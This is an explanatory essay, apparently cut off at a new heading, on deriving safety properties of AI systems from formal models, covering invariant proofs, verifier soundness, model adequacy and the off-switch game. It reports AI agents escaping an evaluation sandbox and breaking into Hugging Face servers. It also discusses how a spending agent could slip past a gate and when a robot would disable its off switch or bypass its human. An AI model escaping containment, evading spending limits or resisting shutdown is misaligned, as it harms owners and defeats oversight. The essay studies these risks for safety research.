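# Deriving safety properties of AI systems from formal mathematical models

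## Formal models, safety properties and derivations

Deriving a safety property of an AI system means proving, from a mathematical description of the system, that it will never do some particular harmful thing. The method comes from computer science. Robert Floyd published a way to prove facts about single programs in 1967, and engineers later applied such proofs to commercial hardware and software. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the users. A well-known success, cited in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is seL4, an operating system core that its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do.

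It is not yet known whether the method can work for advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that it should be used there, because AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as aircraft and nuclear power plants, which must meet exceptionally strict standards. They think experiments alone cannot provide the confidence such standards demand. The reader needs a few terms to judge this argument, and several of them have weaker meanings in this field than in ordinary speech.

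### Model, specification, derivation

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system from which one can deduce consequences. For example, a formal model of a crossroads with two traffic lights, each either red or green, lists the four combinations of colours, identifies the starting one (both red), and gives the permitted changes: only one light changes at a time, and a light may turn green only while the other is red. Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) describes algorithms in much the same form, as "state machines" with a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation that determines which states may follow which. In real cases, the relation can run to hundreds of lines, and the set of states is usually infinite.

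A specification is the formal statement of which events count as bad. At the crossroads it is short: both lights green at once.

A derivation proves a stated property from stated premises, in steps that someone can check. For example, the crossing starts with both lights red. It could reach double green only by a step that turns one light green while the other is already green, and the rules permit no such step, so the crossing never shows double green. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguishes an informal proof, rigorous enough to convince an intelligent sceptic, from a formal proof, detailed and precise enough for a computer to check. The program that checks a formal proof is called a verifier.

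The crossroads proof does not cover wiring. If a relay sticks, the real lights may both show green, even though the proof is still correct about the model. Lee, a Berkeley researcher who studies computers that control physical machinery, uses the word fidelity for how well a model matches its target, and quotes Solomon Golomb, "You will never strike oil by drilling through the map!" Models are still useful, but the claim of model adequacy, that the deployed system can do nothing relevant that the formal model leaves out, needs separate support.

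### Safety properties

Lamport's 1977 paper introduced two kinds of property for programs that run concurrently. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a statement that something must happen. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* messages, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number *n* of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, so the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. Because each process runs at its own speed, their steps can interleave in too many orders to test. Lamport covered every order at once with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

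These definitions were informal. Lamport made the one for safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a slightly different version of it together with a rigorous definition of liveness. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = *s*₀*s*₁*s*₂…, in which a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences. Write σ[*i*] for the first *i* states of σ. Then *P* is a safety property if and only if:

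for every run σ outside *P* there is some *i* such that σ[*i*] followed by β lies outside *P*, for every possible continuation β.

A run that violates a safety property does so by some definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation, so a finite record of the run is enough to show it. "Crossing roads never have green lights at the same time" is a safety property, since one photograph can show a violation. "Every driver eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property, because however long a driver has waited, the light may still change. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, since two minutes of red are enough to violate "every driver gets a green light within two minutes." Many useful requirements combine the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

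An example from AI is the statement that a sandbox, an isolated environment in which developers run software they do not trust, is never escaped. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use it to discuss the events of July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an evaluation sandbox. They got out through the registry that supplied its software packages, the only part of the sandbox that could reach the internet. About 700 agents then broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of that run up to the escape is enough to show that the property was false. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but those finite records of good behaviour could not prove that the property was true.

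In the technical definition of "safety", the bad event only has to be one that occurs at an identifiable point, so it need not harm anyone. Alpern and Schneider count serving a customer out of turn as such an event. A system that does nothing also satisfies many safety properties; for example, traffic lights stuck on red in both directions never show green in both directions at once.

In ordinary use, "safety" is broader than the formal term. Wing glosses it as "Does the system do no harm?", which covers harms that nobody has thought to specify. For example, a lorry may hit a cyclist at the crossroads while both lights obey their rules, and the proof that they are never green together still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "safety" they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not the strict notion of Alpern and Schneider. Using the word more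 broadly does not make the formal work easier, because verification can cover only what someone has formalised. Wing counts some of the properties people want, including transparency and ethics, as not yet formalised and perhaps impossible to formalise. Even a formalised goal can differ from what was intended. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker inequality than the mathematician meant.

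Some claims about risk do not fit the 1985 definition at all. "A serious accident happens in fewer than one run in a million" is about the frequency of accidents over many runs, so no single run can violate it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee either a proof that no violation can occur or a sound upper bound on the probability of one.

### What the proofs are about

Proofs in this field concern an idealised agent, a piece of software, or a system together with its surroundings. A result about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

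An idealised agent is a decision-maker that always chooses the action with the best expected result. The usual formal model of its situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and a rule *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) that gives the probability of moving to state *z*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *z*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Most authors add a reward, a number for each step. Levine uses the partially observable version, in which the agent receives only a noisy observation of the state.

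A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In Levine's notation, π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after the history *h* of everything it has seen and done. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. In models with rewards, the utility is often the sum of the rewards. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probability of each course of events under that policy.

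Levine's example of an agent is a drone that delivers pizza. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose a prompt delivery has a utility of 10, a late one 0 and a crash −1,000. On the fast route the drone delivers promptly 99.5% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95. On the slow route it never crashes and is prompt 60% of the time, for an expected utility of 6, so the maximiser takes the slow route. If a crash has a utility of only −100, the fast route's expected utility rises to 9.45, and the maximiser takes that route instead. Changing this one utility makes the drone's behaviour dangerous, even though its reasoning contains no error.

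The drone can also go wrong with a good utility function. Levine points out that if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. The map is part of the drone's world model, a formal model of how its actions affect its surroundings, and that model may not match the world.

The standard reason for describing an agent by numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that they do not flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing both lotteries with a third in the same proportion never reverses the choice between them. Such an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Real agents only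 approximate this, because exact calculation would require a search over exponentially many courses of events. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of this account.

In proofs about software, Wing writes *M* ⊨ *P* for "*M* satisfies *P*", where *M* might be a program and *P* might be freedom from deadlock, the condition in which processes wait for one another forever. *M* can also be a neural network, a large array of numbers set by training, which people can seldom read as they read a program. *P* may then be robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change the label the network gives it. Nobody expects a network to work on every conceivable input, so Wing adds the data *D* to the formula, which becomes *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*. She then asks how anyone can trust the description of data that the network has not yet been given.

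For a system in its surroundings, the formula becomes *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*. *M* could be a self-driving car with a vision network inside it, and *E* the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. Most of the harms that people worry about occur at this level, where the premises are also weakest. *Sciduction* (2012) warns that engineers can miss bugs when they model the environment incorrectly. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* notes that the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, while a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. Dalrymple and colleagues build their programme around this third object. They want a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that issues a checkable certificate.

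### Models that rest on a record

People instead accept many models because their predictions have matched observations, as they accept a weather forecast. Such models are empirically validated. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same. The conclusion may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

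The consequences of a formal model follow with certainty from its premises, even if no one has ever observed the system. The evidence for an empirically validated model is its record of correct predictions, and the next prediction could always be wrong. Kang and Kim argue that a verifier can settle whether a derivation from a formal model is correct, because that is a mathematical question, but that no verifier can settle whether an estimated probability is the true one, because the true value depends on the world.

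The same equations can play both roles. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge derives it from laws of mechanics that scientists accept on their record. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Some AI researchers hope for a similar combination. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models from experience in a form that also permits formal analysis. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the literature on world models, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that they are safe, since errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can all lead to an unsafe decision.

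### Claims about development in stages

A staged development claim is the claim that developers can make AI more capable in steps while securing safety at each step. Steve Omohundro, a contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a staged strategy that relies on proof, but developers' own frameworks have relied mainly on evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an early example, the AI Safety Levels that the developer Anthropic introduced in 2023. Systems at the first level posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. The second level was for systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and the third for systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Precautions were to increase with the level. In that version, Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth and higher levels in the same detail, although they were meant for systems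 at or beyond human intelligence. Developers who rely on such a scheme as a reason to go ahead are assuming that adequate precautions will be ready for systems that nobody can yet describe.

A claim of this kind is about a sequence of systems, but a proof that today's system satisfies *P* applies only to today's *M*. The more capable system that people build next, perhaps with the current one's help, is a different *M*. It may also face a different *E*, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise everyone to assume that it will. A good safety record has a similar weakness, since five safe stages are observations of earlier systems and not of the next one.

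How far a staged development claim can be trusted therefore depends on three questions. Can anyone derive the safety of an advanced AI system, and if so, for which of the three objects? What makes a derivation from a model valid for the machine people actually run? And what can a developer conclude about a stage that does not exist yet from a proof, compared with a record of past safety?

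## What makes a derivation valid for a real system

An AI agent that orders supplies needs access to money, and its owner will want to limit how much it can spend. Suppose the owner puts a gate between the agent and the bank. The agent sends the gate a request with a cost *c*, and the gate allows it only when *s* + *c* ≤ 100, where *s* is the sum spent so far. It is easy to prove that an agent behind this gate never spends more than 100, but a real agent could still exceed that limit in fairly obvious ways.

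### A proof about a spending gate

The formal model has one variable, *s*, which starts at 0. When the gate allows a request, *s* becomes *s* + *c*, and when it refuses, *s* stays the same. Costs are never negative. The bad event is *s* > 100 and the invariant is *s* ≤ 100. The proof has the three steps that Kang and Kim describe as the usual shape of a safety proof for a program:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 ≤ 100.
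2. Every step preserves it. If the gate allows a request, the new sum is *s* + *c*, which the gate has just found to be at most 100. If the gate refuses, the sum does not change.
3. The invariant rules out the bad event, because no number is both at most 100 and greater than 100.

By induction on the number of requests, *s* never exceeds 100, however many requests the agent makes. The proof uses no facts about the agent, so the limit holds whether the requests come from a ten-line script or from a system much cleverer than its owner.

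Finding an invariant is often harder than this. Suppose the gate approves a request at one moment and the bank pays it a little later. Two requests for 60 arrive together, the gate compares each with *s* = 0 and approves both, and the agent spends 120. This could not happen in the first model, where approval and payment were a single step. The repaired gate also tracks *p*, the total approved but not yet paid, and allows a request only when *s* + *p* + *c* ≤ 100. The sum spent now stays within the limit, but *s* ≤ 100 no longer works as the invariant, because a state with *s* = 90 and *p* = 60 satisfies it and the next payment could break it. The repaired gate never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. The stronger condition *s* + *p* ≤ 100 works as the invariant because the gate checks it before each approval and a payment only moves money from *p* to *s*. Since *p* is never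 negative, *s* ≤ 100 follows.

Suppose the simpler gate has approved charges of 80 so far. The agent finds a card number saved in a web browser and charges 500 to it directly. The gate's record still shows 80, but the owner has lost 580. The proof is still correct, because *s* is the sum of the costs that the gate allowed. The owner took *s* to be the total money spent, which was true only while every charge went through the gate.

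### The four conditions

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof accepted by a verifier shows that a deployed system is safe. The verifier must be sound, meaning it accepts only genuine proofs. The theory used in the proof must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. The definitions must express what people meant, and the model must represent the deployed system adequately. In Kang and Kim's account, the risk remains in these four conditions, because the proof itself doesn't establish any of them.

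A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, relies on a component called the kernel to make the final decision on each proof. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows, but in 2026 several people got Lean's kernel to accept one. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

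Six days later the developers fixed a more serious bug, which an attacker could exploit even when the user ran comparator. Ramana Kumar had used the bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the false proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

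Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after finding them with the company's internal models. In one kernel bug, the kernel stored which pairs of expressions it had found equal and chained them together. After matching *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal, even where its own test would not have matched them. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda, a second checker, caught both. But nanoda accepted the false proof that used the other kernel bug, so a second checker helps only where it doesn't share the first one's bugs.

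All three routes require a deliberately constructed input, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) treats them as a concern for people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who check only their own work. An advanced AI system that supplies the proof of its own safety would be an untrusted source, and AI systems can already search for such bugs, since they found these.

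Users also rely on code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function outside the kernel that extracts substrings. The Lean 4.34.0 release notes list a fix to that function, whose mathematical description did not match the code that ran.

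Kang and Kim suggest running a second, independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect. None of this is necessary for the proof about the spending gate, which a reader can check by hand, but proofs about larger systems are too long to check that way.

A sound verifier shows that the theorem follows from a fixed set of axioms and rules, called the theory. If the theory is inconsistent, every statement follows from it, including "*s* never exceeds 100" for a gate with no limit. Kang and Kim explain why a safety property requires only that the theory be consistent. Suppose the theory proves that *s* never exceeds 100, but this is false of the model. Then some finite list of requests, perhaps 60 followed by 70, takes *s* above 100. A theory that contains basic arithmetic can prove this by adding the requests. It therefore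 proves both that *s* never exceeds 100 and that *s* reaches 130, which makes it inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, any safety property it proves is true of the model.

The argument depends on the counterexample being finite, so it does not apply to liveness properties. A consistent theory can prove that the gate will eventually answer a request even if the gate never does.

Nobody can remove the assumption of consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory. Kang and Kim still count this as progress, because every proof in the theory shares that one assumption, which logicians have studied for a century, while the safety of each new program is a new claim.

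The specification's definitions must cover what the owner cares about. Suppose the owner cares about debts as well as payments, but the specification defines spending as money that has left the account. If the agent signs a contract for a service that costs 90 a month for at least twelve months, the gate records 90 and the theorem holds, but the owner is committed to paying at least 1,080.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that no formal method can close this gap, because people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. They added that checking a program against its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, engineers change the program with the specification in mind, or change the specification in light of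 what the program did. For example, an owner who noticed the twelve-month contract might add "debts do not count" to the specification, and the proof would then succeed.

The same difficulty arises in pure mathematics. OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue of machine-produced mathematics includes a formal statement about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Lean can confirm that the statement in the file follows from the axioms, but a person has to read the definitions to confirm that the function in the file is the one number theorists study. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue lists its own review status as unchecked.

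The charge to the saved card was a failure of model adequacy. Kang and Kim use the word "schema" for the rules that connect each symbol in a model to something in the world. The gate's schema determines which real events count as requests. Nobody can find a mistake in the schema by reasoning within the model, where the schema is a definition, so someone has to compare the model with the deployed system. A theorem about the zeta function doesn't need this check because it makes no claim about a deployed system.

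With a gate, the owner doesn't have to prove anything about the agent, but must show that every route to the money passes through the gate. The owner can list and check the routes when there is one bank account and one key, but nobody can be sure the list is complete if the agent can open accounts, sell things or persuade a colleague to pay an invoice. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had tested its sandbox against a model in which the software registry could only fetch packages. A valid proof about that model would not have prevented the agents from getting out of the real sandbox.

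### Testing the premises

Proofs about advanced AI often need more premises than the proof about the gate does, for example about the system's goals or how training shaped it. Before gathering evidence for these premises, it helps to check whether they can all be true together and how the conclusion changes if one is slightly false.

Suppose a designer adds to the gate's rules the premise that the agent always pays a bill of 120 in full through the gate. No system can satisfy both the rules and this premise. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, so the designer can prove that spending never exceeds 100 and that the agent is harmless in every other way. A verifier will accept these proofs because each step is correct. The logical fault is the same as in an inconsistent theory, but it is far more likely here because the designer may have written the premises recently. The designer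 can rule out a contradiction by showing one run in which all the premises hold. For the original gate, a run with a single allowed request for 30 is enough. Ideally, the agent does some useful work in that run, because if only an idle agent can satisfy the premises, the theorem does not apply to any agent that does useful work.

Premises about real systems are seldom exactly true, so the conclusion should also hold when they are slightly wrong. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise wrote that if axioms are close to the facts, the conclusions will be too, provided that the world is "continuous enough". De Millo and colleagues denied that programs are continuous, because changing a single bit can break one. The gate example shows that whether the conclusion still holds depends on which premise is slightly wrong.

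Suppose the gate rounds each cost to the nearest whole unit before recording it. Each record can fall short of the true cost by at most 0.5, so after *n* charges the true total is at most 100 + *n*/2. This bound is 105 after ten charges, so the theorem is still nearly right, but it rises to 600 after a thousand. An agent that had noticed the rounding could spend 400 by making a thousand charges of 0.40, each of which the gate would record as zero.

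The premise that every charge passes through the gate is more fragile. If *k* charges escape, each of at most *m*, the total is at most 100 + *km*. Without a limit on *m*, one escaped charge can be for any amount, even if the gate catches the other 999,999 in a million. The owner could ask the bank to refuse any charge above 20, so that three escaped charges would add at most 60. The guarantee would then weaken gradually as more charges escape, instead of disappearing. This limit matters more for a capable agent than for a machine that fails at random, because an agent pursuing something the gate refuses has a reason to look for a charge that escapes.

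### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what a proof can establish about a running program. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues opposed a movement that wanted programmers to prove their programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and the result survives, rather than by checking long chains of logic. A published proof alone guarantees little. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

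They argued that a proof that a program is correct gets no such treatment, because it is long and dull and nobody will ever read it. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program meets its specification, but not how safe it is or what it does outside the limits it was designed for. They also predicted a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive. They pointed to the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The owner of the spending gate would make the same mistake by cancelling the bank's limit once the proof was finished.

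*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) claimed that nobody could verify a system large enough for real work, and that the verifier's message would always be "NOT VERIFIED". The seL4 kernel refutes that, and automatic checkers made the shortage of human readers matter less than expected. The paper was right that confidence has a social side, although much of it now concerns the checker rather than the individual proof. People trust Lean's kernel partly because outsiders attack it and publish what they find, and the developers then repair it in public. Lamport, who answered the paper that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, has written that it made some excellent observations but wrongly framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and a wholly unrealistic view held only by verification's most naive supporters.

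The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that a program's performance cannot be guaranteed, even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure that one can prove things about, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical, causal system, and people can learn what such a system will do only through experience, which leaves some uncertainty. He was disputing a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. On Fetzer's view, the proof about the spending gate does not establish with certainty how any actual gate will behave, even one that the agent cannot bypass, because a memory chip might fail and turn a recorded 90 into 10.

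Fetzer's paper caused an uproar. Barwise surveyed the replies the following year and concentrated on those that did more than accuse Fetzer of ignorance. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young answered that if engineers model a computer down to its logic gates, the model differs very little from the machine. A physical gate does not always behave like the Boolean function it implements, but the difference hardly matters. They wrote that denying any useful relation between the model and the machine would mean denying that physical science is possible. They gave up the claim to mathematical certainty and described the aim of verification as highly accurate prediction. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that verifiers had oversold their work, but that Fetzer had overlooked the difference between the reasons why a program works and the reasons people have for believing that it does.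 A proof gives people reasons for believing that a program works, by showing that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

Barwise thought that Fetzer's opponents had conceded too much by treating verification as an empirical science. The theorems are real mathematics, but they are about a model, and he called the habit of forgetting this the "Fallacy of Identification". He considered models of computers better than most, because people designed the machines and understand how they work.

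Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reaches a similar view from decades of work on proof software. He writes that Fetzer's argument defeats only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. When he asked Gerwin Klein how the seL4 team tests its fully verified kernel, Klein said that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, the system's speed, and whether the interface is the one that people intended.

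These replies are convincing for computers, but they also show where proofs about AI agents will be weaker. Bevier, Smith and Young could rely on a close fit between model and machine because manufacturers build logic gates to behave like Boolean functions and reject the ones that don't. Nobody builds banks, colleagues and websites to match the model of a spending agent. The spending gate's code may fit its model as closely as any chip, but the claim that all the money passes through the gate is about the outside world, where the fit is loose and changes whenever somebody saves a card number.

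### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer who accepts all this still has to decide how much confidence a proof deserves. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to think about it. They were writing about estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, and they observed that such an estimate gives the probability of harm on the assumption that the argument for it is sound. Write *H* for the harm and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

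P(*H*) = P(*H* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*H* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose someone proves that the risk of a disaster is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10⁻². The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even a proof that the harm is impossible would leave the total at about 10⁻⁵, because it would only reduce P(*H* | *A*), the risk if the argument is sound, to zero.

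A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate, and they admit that people have very little idea what number to use. The formula cannot give a total without that number, but it still shows that reducing the proved figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would achieve almost nothing.

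"Probing the Improbable" divides soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model is adequate, and the calculations are correct. A proof checker helps with the calculations. Suppose a modelling error and a calculation error each have a probability of 10⁻³, and the probability of failure given either error is 10⁻². The total risk from these errors is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A perfect proof checker would eliminate the calculation errors and bring this down to 10⁻⁵, but no proof checker can reduce the remaining risk, which comes from modelling errors.

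Errors in models have had serious consequences even in careful work. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, relied on an argument of about 30 steps that the machine had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance per year of producing particles that would destroy the Earth. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument used the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody would be alive to record the opposite result. Their corrected bound was below 10⁻¹², so the conclusion was right, although the original argument had not established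 it.

The chance that a derivation contains an error can also overstate the risk of harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist had put the odds of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. It suggests a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment contains an error, and argues that this chance must account for most of the upper bound on the risk. That is correct for the upper bound, but the chance of an error equals the risk only if a flawed assessment makes disaster certain. Similarly, an owner whose proof about the spending gate contained a mistake would not necessarily have lost any money.

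Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that harm requires several of them to fail together. The bank's limit on each charge can provide one for the gate. If the limit fails once in a hundred times, independently of any flaw in the proof, and the risk when both fail is still 10⁻², the second term falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. This calculation assumes independence, but an agent that obtained the owner's bank password could defeat both safeguards by raising the limit and making its own payments.

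If an argument is flawed, the risk may also be much higher for AI agents than in Ord and colleagues' examples. An agent that wants to spend more than 100 has a reason to find whatever the proof left out, whereas astronomers' mistakes in calculating an asteroid's path do not affect where it goes.

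## Theorems about idealised agents

The proof about the spending gate holds whatever the agent's goal is. Other theorems assume that an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and derive its behaviour from its goal. Many of them concern whether such an agent would let people switch it off. Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation is a useful subgoal for a robot with almost any goal. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

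### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would not disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action and aims to do what is best for a human, but is uncertain how much she would value the action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

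Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows the true value and never errs, the options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring beats acting by 4, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. It beats switching off by 6, because she allows a gain of 10 in the other 60%. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two numbers, here 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human the incentive is never negative, whatever the robot believes, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because the human's choice gives the robot information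 about the value of its action.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only when *e* < 0.4. If the robot gives the good outcome probability *p* instead of 0.6, the same calculation shows that it defers only when *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted. A robot that is 99% sure of +10 will bypass a human who errs more than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain of +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring, so it never gains from deferring and loses if the human errs at all.

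Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore its passenger. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. For adults they use a milder model of error, in which the human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), so most of her mistakes occur when little is at stake. A larger β means a less rational human. In the example above, β = 5 gives an error rate of about 12% and makes deferring worth about 4.8. The robot stops deferring when β reaches about 25. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms in a different formal setting that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when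 the human is imperfectly rational.

Designers can make a robot so doubtful that it defers when acting would be better. Suppose that the action is good 99% of the time and the human errs 5% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.8 on average and deferring 9.4. A robot designed to believe that the action is good only 60% of the time will defer, losing an average of 0.4 per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so it may be harder to give more complex systems an incentive to accept oversight.

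The result also depends on why the robot is switched off. If lightning switches it off half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot would rather act. The result requires the human's decision to carry information that the robot can't get more easily elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could disable its switch, find out the action's true value some other way, and then decide, that plan would be worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to one who ever errs.

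The game also leaves out anything relevant that the robot knows and the human doesn't. Suppose a robot wants to delete a file. The human knows whether she still needs it, and the robot knows whether a backup exists. There is a 50% chance that she needs the file and, independently, a 50% chance that there is a backup. Deleting the file is worth 10 if she doesn't need it, 5 if she needs it and there is a backup, and −10 if she needs it and there is no backup. If the robot always asks, a human who needs the file expects −2.5 from the deletion and rightly refuses, so asking is worth 5 on average. When the robot knows there is a backup, deleting the file without asking is worth 7.5 on average. It therefore bypasses a human who has made no mistake, unless it can tell her about the backup and she believes it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which each side has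 private information of this kind.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

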